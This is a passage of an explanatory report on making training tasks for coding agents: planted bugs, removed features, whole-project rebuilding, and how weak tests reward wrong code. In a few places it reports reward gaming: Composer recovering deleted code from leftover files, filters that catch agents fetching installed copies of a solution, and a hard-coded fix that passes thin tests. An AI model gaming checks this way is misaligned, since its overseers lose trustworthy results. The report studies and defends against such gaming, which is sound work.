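Many builders share that worry. In *SWE-Hub*, Baidu's Qianfan Team (2026) objects that planted faults usually sit inside one function or file. Real failures often come from a mismatch between two modules, a configuration setting, or a change in one place that causes symptoms in another. An agent that has only practised on planted faults might learn to look for an odd line near the failing test, but not to trace a failure through a large system. For this reason, SWE-Hub includes an agent that creates faults across modules.

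Planted faults can be much smaller than real ones, but they are similar in size to the real faults in SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-Lego, which mixes both kinds, the fix for a real fault changes 3.7 files and 138 lines on average, while the fix for a planted one changes 1.0 files and 19 lines. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified change 1.2 files and about 14 lines, so a good score on that benchmark is not much evidence that an agent can handle larger faults.

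Some evidence suggests that planted faults are easier to notice than accidental ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs with different faults in them. The models missed 28 of 504 faults that a language model had made while writing the design, but only 9 of 504 planted single-operator changes. However, this tested reviewing, and a coding agent usually starts with a report that something is wrong.

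Evidence is mixed on whether planted repair tasks are easier than real ones. Tao and colleagues' teacher model produced 9,100 fully successful rollouts from 13,710 planted tasks but only 5,010 from 18,409 real ones, so the planted tasks were much easier. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they planted faults in the same files that SWE-bench Verified's real faults come from. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 92% of the real tasks, 75% to 78% of those that other models had planted on request, and 61% to 71% of those that came from other models' rewrites. People had checked the real tasks for clarity, while a model had written the descriptions of the planted ones, so the lower solve rates may reflect vague descriptions rather than harder faults. The real tasks have also been public for years, so the model may have seen their solutions in training.

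People find rewrites hard to tell from real faults. Pham and colleagues showed 11 Python programmers a mixture of both, and the programmers labelled 55% correctly, only slightly better than guessing. In Chen and colleagues' study, three engineers saw a planted fault beside a real one and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the planted fault 52% of the time when it came from the best set of rewrites, and much less often when it had been planted on request. The engineers were judging how typical a fault looked, which differs slightly from realism because some real faults are strange.

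Planted faults also cover code that has no recorded bugs. Developers write most tests alongside code that already works, and no recorded bug makes those tests fail. For the web framework Flask, SWE-bench's method took about 38 hours of work to yield 11 tasks, which broke 15 of 207 tests. Yang and colleagues planted 267 faults for $2.47 in model fees, and together these broke 422 of 474 tests.

Getting varied faults within a single file is harder. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to plant faults in the same files 200 times each, only 62% of the usable faults were distinct. The figure was 88% for a model they had trained on 13,407 reversed real fixes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) goes further by rewarding a model for the faults it plants.

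### Accidental and deliberate faults

BugPilot is the most direct test of whether natural-looking faults make better training material. Sonwane and colleagues had the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, add features to SWE-smith's repositories in one condition and deliberately plant subtle bugs in them in the other.

The accidental faults were harder for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41% of them, compared with 55% of the agent's deliberate faults and 66% of SWE-smith's. GPT-5 solved more of each kind, in the same order, but the weaker GPT-4o did worst on the deliberate faults. When a model sorted the faults by type, the accidental ones were spread more evenly and looked more like real ones, while SWE-smith's were mostly errors of logic and conditions. However, the accidental faults are larger than real ones, touching 4.2 files and adding about 416 lines on average, because they include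 a whole new feature.

For the training comparison, the group first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 rollouts from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which brought it to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They then continued with about 1,200 further rollouts from a single source:

| Source of the extra rollouts | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Agent's deliberate faults | 49.9% |
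| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym (real past changes) | 50.7% |
| Agent's accidental faults | 51.9% |

Sonwane and colleagues conclude that accidental faults train models more efficiently. The scores suggest this, but the lead over R2E-Gym is only six tasks in 500, averaged over three runs of the benchmark. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the accidental faults lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same faults produced slightly higher scores of 52.4% for the larger model and 42.2% for the smaller.

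If training on large, spread-out faults helps an agent make large repairs, the advantage should be clearest on the 40 benchmark tasks that need changes to several files. Over three runs of these tasks, the larger model succeeded in two of 120 attempts after imitating rollouts on accidental faults, and in three of 120 after imitating rollouts on SWE-smith's faults. These successes are far too few to show a difference, and the objection about multi-file repairs remains unanswered for both kinds of fault.

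Other training comparisons are also inconclusive. With 1,000 rollouts each, Pham and colleagues' model solved 11.7% of SWE-bench Lite after training on rewrites and 11.3% after training on real faults. It had solved 11.0% before any training, so neither set helped much. With all the data, it solved 15.3% after training on rewrites and 13% after training on real faults. The difference is seven tasks, and the rewrite set was larger, with 9,459 faults against 2,438. Tao and colleagues found that real tasks gave most of the benefit and that adding planted ones raised the score further.

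A smaller set of planted faults can be better than a larger one. *RXSynth* (2026) cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which synthetic bugs chosen for their closeness to real ones beat a larger unfiltered set. A builder with a limited budget for rollouts would do well to start with rewrites and reversed changes, and to use rule-based edits to easily add variety across many repositories. Faults planted on request are plentiful but gave the weakest training results in both SWE-smith and BugPilot.

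Chen and colleagues measured about 2.3 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) for each accidental fault, compared with 35,000 to 63,000 for a rewrite. The supply of accidental faults may also shrink, because a model that adds features without breaking anything produces no tasks. Sonwane and colleagues suggest letting the weaker student model make the mistakes instead.

In the table below, the figures for accidental faults come from Chen and colleagues and from BugPilot. The other costs, yields and solve rates come from SWE-smith. Costs are model fees per usable fault, excluding the task description. Solve rates are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, except those for accidental faults, which are for Claude Sonnet 4 in a different harness.

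| Method | Cost | Yield | Difficulty | Likeness to real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edit | None | 40% in Python, 17% in JavaScript | 75% solved | Low: a few lines in one function or class |
| Fault planted on request | 0.7 cents | 56% | 61% or 80% solved (the paper gives both) | Low: engineers seldom found it the more typical |
| Rewrite from the docstring | 11 cents | 35% | 51% solved | Fairly high: a genuine mistake, but in one function |
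| Reversed past change | 16 cents | 34% | 56% solved | High: a real change, undone in newer code |
| Combined faults | None beyond the parts | 97% | Rated harder than single faults | Low: several unrelated faults at once |
| Accident while adding a feature | 2.3 million tokens | Lower than for rewrites | 41% solved | High in type, but much larger than most |

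## Removing features or whole programs to create building tasks

A program with a planted fault almost works, and the agent has to find the fault. A builder can instead remove a complete feature, leaving a program that works but does less, and ask the agent to write the feature again. The agent then has to read a description of the feature, learn how the surrounding code works, and add code that fits.

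Suppose the parcel function belongs to a small command-line program that also offers insurance. The insurance feature consists of a file that calculates the premium, an `--insure` option, a line that adds the premium to the total, and several tests. If the builder deletes only the file, the program crashes when a customer asks for insurance, so the result is a repair task. If the builder deletes all of these parts, the program still prices uninsured parcels correctly. The task statement could then be "Add an `--insure` option that takes the value of the goods and adds 1% of it to the price, with a minimum of 2 euros." The insurance tests become the fail-to-pass tests, the remaining tests are the pass-to-pass tests, and the deleted code is the reference solution.

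### Deleting one feature

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used such tasks to train its model Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent receives a codebase with many tests and deletes code and files so that particular features disappear while everything else keeps working. The model in training then rebuilds the missing features, and the tests supply the reward.

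Composer came to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Feature deletion was one of several sources of tasks. Cursor found the method useful enough for a commercial model but gives no separate figures for it, so its contribution is unclear. In these tasks, the model sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files.

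A project's history can be used to choose what to remove. *Change2Task* (2026) looks for a past change that added a feature, then removes that feature from the current version of the project. For example, a past change to Towncrier, a tool that assembles release notes, let users choose which section of the notes an entry belongs to. The code had developed further since then, so an agent removed the feature in its current form and left the later improvements around it.

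These tasks can be very hard. On 500 *Change2Task* tasks, including 236 feature additions and 180 bug fixes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 at least once in three attempts, Grok 4.6 solved 62, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one. A low solve rate may mean that a task is difficult, or that its statement leaves out something the tests require.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks against several such defects. An agent reads a project's documentation and code, picks a substantial feature, and removes it along with its tests. The remaining tests must still pass. New, hidden tests must fail without the feature and pass when it is restored. They should also accept solutions that work differently inside. The task builders also check the task statement for implementation details, rebuild any files that the program generates from its own source code, and search the image for surviving copies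 of the feature. Each task must then give consistent results in three trials with the same memory and processor limits as in training.

Rebuilding a removed feature is still easier in one respect than adding a new one. The original developers designed the rest of the program with the feature in place, so an agent seldom has to reorganise the existing code. The price calculation, for example, may already have a convenient point for adding extra charges. The task statement is also unusually complete because its writer could consult the finished code, whereas a real customer who asks for insurance may not have thought about a minimum premium.

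### CodeMidas: tasks from source code alone

In *CodeMidas*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, agents write the task statement and the tests from source code alone. The method needs neither the large set of tests that Cursor's method requires nor the recorded change that *Change2Task* requires. In principle, it could be used on the many projects that have no tests. The researchers, most of them at the electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University, published the work in September 2026.

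An agent first searches the code and build files for a feature that someone can trigger and observe from outside the program, such as a command that prints a result, a function that returns a value, or a library object whose state changes between calls. The agent prioritizes features that require understanding several parts of the codebase.

The agent starts from the public entry point and traces which code belongs to the feature and which code other features share. It removes the core of the feature and adjusts the rest so that the project makes sense as a starting point. It revises the task statement and the choice of what to remove together, since removing another function may require telling the solver more. The finished statement specifies the inputs, visible behaviour and public names, and leaves the choice of algorithms and helper functions to the solver.

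To write the tests, an agent turns each requirement into inputs, including boundary cases, and runs the original program on them. For the insurance option, it might find that insuring goods worth 100, 200 and 1,000 euros adds 2, 2 and 10 euros to the price. Testing for different results makes it hard to pass by always returning the same number. The tests check only what the statement specifies. For example, if a negative value must cause a certain type of error, the tests don't check the wording of the error message.

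Another agent then reviews every test for requirements that the statement doesn't support, such as exact wording or an incidental order of results. If a test depends on an internal function that a solver would have no reason to create, and no check of visible behaviour can replace that test, the group rejects the task.

Next, an agent installs the dependencies and deletes compiled files, cached copies and the project's own tests of the feature. The group runs the new tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the program without the feature and pass in the four that hold the original code. Six runs catch badly flaky tests but miss many mildly flaky ones.

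Since all of these checks use either the original code or none, Ye and colleagues also had agents attempt the tasks, and used the attempts as three further filters:

- An agent looks for a way to obtain the solution without writing it, for instance by finding an installed copy of the same project. The group drops the task if a separate review confirms that the trick works.
- A coding agent makes four attempts, and a reviewing agent judges from the statement whether each one is correct. If the tests accept an attempt that the reviewer considers wrong, or reject one it considers right, the reviewer looks for a defect in the tests.
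- A frontier model makes several attempts. The group keeps only tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because uniform results may point to a defect and would teach GRPO nothing.

The review depends on a model's judgement, so a mistake that both the coder and the reviewer make will go unnoticed. The filter for mixed results uses a different model from the one being trained, so some of the remaining tasks may be too hard or too easy for the student.

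The finished collection has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases. That is fewer than two tasks per codebase, compared with about 390 in SWE-smith. This variety should help, since SWE-smith's student models improved when their training tasks came from more repositories. The tasks cover 23 languages, led by Python with 21%, TypeScript with 18% and Go with 16%. Another 12.5% come from C++ projects, which Guo and colleagues had found hard to set up.

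The tasks are also larger than typical repairs. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, about ten times as many as the average fix in SWE-bench Verified. Two thirds of the solutions touch at least two source files.

### What CodeMidas training changed

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO, using 32 attempts per task and a reward of 1 or 0. An attempt could last up to 500 turns. After training, the model did better on all five outside benchmarks:

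- On DeepSWE, which tests repairs, its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7%.
- On ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.
- On Terminal-Bench, which covers work in a command-line terminal, its pass rate rose from 63.7% to 72.2%.
- It also improved on SWE-bench Pro and on a test of translating C programs into Rust.

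Practice rebuilding features therefore helped with other kinds of work. The group did not train the same model on planted bugs, or by imitation on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method would have worked as well.

To find out how much the filters matter, the group also trained on smaller random subsets and on about 8,000 tasks taken before cleaning and filtering. The scores are percentages:

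| Training tasks | DeepSWE | 200 held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7 | 44.7 |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |

Training on the 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than training on the 8,000 unfiltered ones, both on the two tests in the table and on SWE-bench Pro. Even 1,000 filtered tasks gave slightly better results than the unfiltered set on the two tests shown. Some of these differences are small, and on SWE-bench Pro the full filtered set led by only 0.6 points. On 200 tasks with three attempts each, a score near 43% has a standard error of 2.0 to 3.5 points, depending on how similar the attempts are. The results consistently favour filtering, but they don't show which filter helped, because the unfiltered sample went through none of them.

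The evidence that more filtered tasks are better is weaker than it appears from the table. The published learning curves end at step 70. If each step uses one batch of 32 tasks, as seems likely from the settings, 70 steps use 2,240 tasks. The runs with 3,000 and 5,545 tasks would then both have ended before using every task once, so the larger pool could hardly have helped. The difference between them might come from which tasks each run drew.

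The way the model worked also changed. Early in training, it made about 27 distinct reads and searches before its first edit, and later about 40. It worked out more of its code in its reasoning before writing it to a file. After its last edit, it ran an average of 2.5 different checks, up from 2.0. Reading and searching also increased on the three outside benchmarks the group examined. The change in the length of attempts varied by benchmark, with attempts growing from 37 to 50 turns on SWE-bench Pro and shrinking from 155 to 123 on ProgramBench.

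Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model and found no clear benefit from more reading. Attempts with more reading passed only 0.7 points more often, well within the margin of error. Attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 6.6. The checks may have caught mistakes, but they may also have been easier to write in attempts that were already going well.

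### Rebuilding whole projects

When a feature of 142 lines is missing, most of the program remains as a guide. A builder can also remove all of the code and leave the agent only a description or, as in MindForge, documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. *ProgramGym* (2026) has 1,648 tasks in which the agent reproduces an entire program in C, C++, Go or Rust. One attempt often takes more than 256,000 tokens, more than many models can take in at once, so the agent works in up to five rounds. The researchers selected a model's attempts by the share of tests passed and kept them as training examples.

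*From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) introduced RepoFactory, which produced 10,159 whole-project tasks. It uses Python projects with at least five source files, fewer than 40,000 lines and tests that all pass in a fresh container without network access. The median project has 4,200 lines in 26 files. One agent writes a specification and a list of the public functions and classes that a solution must provide. A script checks that the list includes everything the tests import, since an otherwise correct solution would fail if it used different names. The solver receives the specification, the list and a workspace with the dependencies installed.

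The names and much of the structure are fixed in advance, so the agent practices implementing a design more than creating one.

RepoFactory can revise a task after creating it, in what its developers call the Environment Evolution Loop. An agent changes the original program, the specification and the tests together to raise the score

Q = A · C · S

A is 1 if the original program gets full reward and the untouched workspace gets none, and otherwise it is 0. C measures how strongly the parts of the program depend on each other. It equals R/N², where N is the number of functions and R is the number of ordered pairs in which one function can reach the other through a chain of calls. Each function also counts as reaching itself. S measures the amount of work:

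S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + direct dependencies) − 2

Suppose a parcel-shop program passes the validity check, so A = 1, and has 2,000 lines, four direct dependencies and 100 functions. If each function can reach five functions on average, including itself, then R = 500 and C = 500/10,000 = 0.05. S is 3.30 + 0.70 − 2 = 2.00, so Q = 1 × 0.05 × 2.00 = 0.10.

Now suppose the agent adds another 2,000 lines in 100 functions that call nothing and are never called. S rises to 2.30, but R rises only to 600 while N² rises to 40,000, so C falls to 0.015 and Q to about 0.035. The project has doubled in size, but its score has dropped by two thirds because half of the program is unrelated pieces.

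The loop might still keep this change. In each round the agent chooses either S or C to improve, and RepoFactory keeps a valid revision if the chosen measure rises, even if Q falls. S is also a rough measure of work, because going from four dependencies to nine raises it as much as doubling the code. Still, S is somewhat related to difficulty. The teacher model earned full reward in 23.0% of its attempts at the lowest-S fifth of tasks and 13.4% at the highest-S fifth.

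Calculating Q requires only a test run and an analysis of the code, whereas measuring a solve rate requires many long attempts. Of 500 candidate projects, 169 produced tasks that passed the validity check without repairs, and 347 did when an agent could make up to three repairs. However, the agent can edit the original program and its tests as well as the specification, so the parts of a valid task agree with each other but may no longer match the software that people wrote.

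### What students learned from whole-project rollouts

RepoFactory's developers trained a student model to imitate Qwen3.8-Max, which made five attempts at each task. After cleaning, they kept 10,947 rollouts with a reward above 0.5, covering 5,577 of the 10,159 tasks. Because the reward could take any value from 0 to 1, the student may have imitated some rollouts that left many tests failing. The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning on these tasks would add.

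The student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, went from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, where agents write a complete repository from a description. Its teacher scored 55.9%. Training on whole-project tasks that had not gone through the revision loop brought the student to 41.3%, so the loop added 5.1 of the 22.6 points gained.

In a smaller experiment, the group trained the student on sets of 2,000 rollouts, taken after 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds of revision. As the agent raised S, the student's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 30.2% to 32.9%. Raising C brought it to 32.5%, though not steadily. These gains are small, but the number of rollouts was the same each time, so the content of the tasks probably made some difference.

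The developers also compared RepoFactory with six open collections of software tasks. They used the same teacher, student and cleaning procedure for all of them, with 11,000 rollouts from each of the other collections. The table includes SWE-smith, which has planted faults, and SWE-rebench, which has real past changes and gave the best result of the six on SWE-bench Verified. All scores are percentages.

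| Source of the rollouts | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.8 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 33.7 |
| SWE-smith | 22.6 | 59.4 | 39.0 | 31.5 |
| SWE-rebench | 23.1 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 29.2 |
| RepoFactory without the loop | 41.3 | 70.9 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
| RepoFactory | 46.4 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 40.5 |

RepoFactory's lead on NL2Repo-Bench is unsurprising, since its tasks have almost the same form as the test. The results on SWE-bench Verified are more informative because that benchmark consists of repairs. Training on RepoFactory's whole-project tasks still improved the student's performance there, while training on five of the six other collections reduced it.

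This comparison keeps the training method fixed and changes the tasks, so the reward cannot explain the difference. But whole-project rollouts are probably longer, so the same number of them may contain more training text. The student was also already much better at repairs than the models SWE-smith's rollouts improved in 2025, so it may have had less to gain from training on small repairs.

Developers may choose imitation for practical reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, writes in a report on the market for reinforcement learning environments that imitation is more practical when good rollouts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. The founder of one environment company told Epoch AI that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

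### Could copying software supply enough practice?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, more than a year before CodeMidas and RepoFactory, that tasks of this kind would become the main source of practice for AI models. They had a commercial interest in the idea because their company, Mechanize, builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to leading AI developers. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), citing *Business Insider*, reported that Google had completed a deal to hire staff from Mechanize. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August.

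The essay compares reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers adapted each model to a narrow task with special training data. GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned from so much varied text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, because models train in few environments and do badly outside them. They expect training in thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

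People could not write nearly enough training tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model copies existing software or individual features of it. Each task includes a detailed specification and an original program, whose behavior the copy must match exactly. The first tasks could use small command-line encryption tools, and later ones could use websites, professional software and games. Barnett and colleagues expect this work to teach a model to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep going when a solution only looks good enough.

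They estimate that the necessary tasks would take people about 10,000 years to complete. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. This training used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. To make reinforcement learning comparable in scale to the initial training of leading models, they assume 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. If the number of attempts and repetitions per task stays the same, the task time also grows a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years. They treat 10,000 as the right order of magnitude and acknowledge that more attempts or repetitions per task would change the result.

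Barnett and colleagues compare this amount with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game *GTA V*. The comparison is loose because software project estimates normally count working time, and six years without a break is about 25 years of ordinary work at 2,000 hours a year.

Current collections are far below this scale. If each of RepoFactory's 10,159 projects would take a programmer a month (160 hours), all of them together would take about 185 years of nonstop work, less than 2% of the estimate.

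Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests still take considerable engineering effort to write. They call the tasks somewhat artificial, because programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly, except when they replace an old system or move software to another platform. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, because a model might complete a complex project from a precise design and still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

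Later results support part of the prediction. CodeMidas and RepoFactory show that practice at rebuilding software can improve models' performance on other kinds of programming work. Models have also become much better at copying whole programs. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests this on 25 programs whose source code the model cannot see. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251, and the benchmark's developers estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. These results do not test the larger claim that a thousandfold increase in practice would produce a general ability to adapt.

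Two months after their first essay, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) made an argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that weighs against producing tasks cheaply in bulk. They estimated that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. With 64 attempts per use, a task would cost $480 in computing each time, or $2,400 over a lifetime of five uses, so saving money on the task itself would make little sense. They predicted that within about a year AI developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and would move from automatically generated tasks towards ones that experts spend months preparing.

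CodeMidas supports emphasizing task quality, since a smaller set of filtered tasks produced better results than a larger unfiltered set. But agents rather than human experts did the filtering, and Cursor increased its use of synthetic tasks. Mechanize moved towards carefully made individual tasks. Its *Introducing GBA Eval* presents a single task, in which a model writes an emulator from scratch for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

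In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) disputes a more general version of the claim, without naming the replication essay. He agrees that better environments will help, but doubts that they will speed up AI progress beyond the existing trend. In his view, AI companies were already acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and this produced a substantial part of the progress in those years. A steady trend consists of many such advances that each look exceptional to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones.

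One objection is that companies have only recently begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort must come from other work that was probably almost as useful, so the overall rate should change little. He accepts that it could change a lot if companies had badly neglected environments, but sees little public evidence that they did.

He also expects a great deal of spending, so his disagreement with Barnett and colleagues is mainly about speed. With a twentieth of its budget, a large AI company could spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. In a comment on their cost essay, he agreed with its direction but thought its figure for average spending per environment a year later was too high, by perhaps ten times or more.

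Another objection is that models will soon build good environments themselves, and that progress will then speed up. Greenblatt guessed in September 2025 that models might need about three years to do this mostly on their own, and expected the effect to grow gradually as they took over more of the work. A year later, in CodeMidas, agents chose the features, wrote the tests and checked the tasks, although people had designed the process. Such gains in individual models can't settle the dispute, because Greenblatt already assumed that such improvements would keep arriving.

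## Writing the tests and the task statement

An agent gets its instructions from the task statement, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the tests. If the two conflict, the agent learns to do what the tests require. The builder of a gym therefore has to write the statement and the tests together.

### Wrong solutions that pass and right ones that fail

A verifier can accept a wrong solution because the tests are too weak (a false positive), or reject a correct one because the tests require something missing from the task statement (a false negative).

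The parcel function's two tests allow the first error. Suppose the surcharge for heavy parcels is missing. The agent runs the failing test, sees that a 12-kilogram parcel should cost 9 euros instead of 5, and adds the difference:

```python
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 4
```

Both tests now pass, but a 20-kilogram parcel costs 9 euros instead of 25. The agent may not be trying to cheat, because a flat surcharge fits the one example it has seen. The builder can fix this by testing more weights, along with express delivery, which neither original test covers:

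```python
def test_more_prices():
    assert shipping_cost(11, False) == 7
    assert shipping_cost(20, False) == 25
    assert shipping_cost(12, True) == 18
```

Working programs make such tests cheap to write, since running the original function gives the expected price for any weight.

For the second error, suppose the statement is "Add a function `price_breakdown` that shows how the price of a parcel is made up", and the hidden test is:

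```python
def test_breakdown():
    assert price_breakdown(12, True) == {
        "base": 5, "surcharge": 4, "express": 9}
```

A solution that returns the same three amounts but calls the first one "basic" fails. The builder can add the three names to the statement or loosen the test:

```python
def test_breakdown():
    parts = price_breakdown(12, True)
    assert sum(parts.values()) == shipping_cost(12, True)
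```

The looser test accepts any names, but it also accepts `{"total": 18}`, which gives no breakdown. Putting the names in the task statement is safer here.

### Why hard tasks need stronger tests

Suppose the tests accept every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts at a task are correct, those 20 pass, and so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive 20 of the 28 rewards, or 71%. If only 2 of the 100 attempts are correct, about 10 of the 98 wrong ones also pass, and correct solutions receive only 17% of the rewards.

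If a fraction s of attempts are correct and the tests accept a fraction a of the incorrect ones, the fraction of rewards that go to correct attempts is s / (s + a(1 − s)).

| Attempts that are right | Deserved rewards if tests accept 10% of wrong solutions | Deserved rewards if tests accept 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

For 71% of the rewards on the hardest of these tasks to go to correct solutions, the tests could accept only about 0.8% of wrong solutions, a twelfth as many as before. So a builder who moves to harder tasks as the model improves also has to strengthen the tests.

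GRPO compares attempts within a group, so undeserved rewards can dominate the training signal on a hard task. In eight attempts at the task with a 2% solve rate, there is a 15% chance that at least one is right and a 56% chance that at least one wrong attempt earns a reward.

If the tests' errors are random, training still favours right solutions on average. A right solution earns an average reward of 1 − r, where r is the share of right solutions that the tests reject, and a wrong one earns a, the share of wrong solutions that they accept. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves a signal proportional to the difference, 1 − a − r. If a is 10% and r is 5%, 85% of the signal remains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how far a verifier is from random guessing, which would score zero.

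The errors of weak tests, however, are usually systematic. The flat surcharge passes the two original parcel tests every time, so it gets the same reward as a correct solution, and more attempts cannot average the error away.

### How often tests accept wrong code

HumanEval, an early OpenAI benchmark of 164 short Python problems, averages 9.6 tests per problem, according to *DolphCoder* (2024). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates new test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. The result, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Many of the extra tests were redundant, since a version 47 times smaller was similarly effective.

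The problem also affects tests that professional developers wrote for real projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines patches (proposed code changes) that three agents wrote and that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

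They then built PatchDiff to look for errors that even the full set of tests missed. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the human fix and the related code, and asks for a test that passes with one version and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky ones.

In SymPy, for example, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. Both versions passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which should raise the error, and only the human version raised it.

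PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, so more than their estimated 11.0% of accepted patches may be wrong. By that estimate, the agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the abstract gives 6.2).

The agents' scores averaged 58.5%. If every rejected patch was wrong, the benchmark's tests accepted about 13% of wrong patches, so the 10% in the earlier calculation is realistic. With the same tests, a weaker agent would deserve a smaller share of its rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym accepted at least one wrong patch.

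### How weak tests affect training

Weak tests can stop a model from learning by making everything look correct. In *Themis*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a collection of synthetic programming problems. Rewards quickly approached 1, leaving few differences in reward within groups for GRPO to learn from. The model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 57.2% to 56.7%.

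Removing tasks that were too easy or had too few tests brought the average to 57.7%, and adding tests from Themis to the remaining tasks raised it to 58.8%. To make such tests, a model writes a program that checks whether an input is within the problem's limits, and another that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs. A known solution supplies the expected outputs.

The group also used Themis on TACO, a collection of contest problems. The original tests caught 89.3% of a set of wrong solutions, and the best Themis tests caught 95.6%. For a problem where 2% of attempts are right, this would raise the deserved share of rewards from 16% to 32%. After training with the new tests, four models scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on average than after training with the originals. (For one model, the paper's printed average does not match the scores behind it, so this range uses the scores.)

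Zhang found an even smaller effect in a direct comparison, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 simple Python problems from MBPP. One run used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred extra tests from EvalPlus instead. The original tests inflated the rewards by 8.4 points. On held-out problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

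The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewards going to wrong solutions did not grow over the 400 training steps. In this experiment, weak tests seem to have rewarded the model's existing mistakes but not taught it new ones. The result may not hold for larger models, longer training or harder tasks. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by other researchers in which systematically accepting wrong answers made performance level off too low or even collapse.

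Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and confirmed an error in about 48%. Faults in the tests caused some of the other rejections, so adding a hundred tests can also add false rejections.

Random errors in test results do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed test results at random while training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. When they reversed the results for whole groups of attempts, the model's score stayed within one point of its error-free score at error rates up to 20%, although the uncertainty allows for a larger loss. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the final score from 88.4% to 86.3% at an error rate of 10%.

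These figures offer a gym builder little reassurance, because the researchers sampled new errors each time the model saw a problem, while a weak test makes the same error on every attempt. The experiments also all used short, self-contained programs, whereas CodeMidas, which used larger features, benefited from filtering.

### Auditing tasks before training

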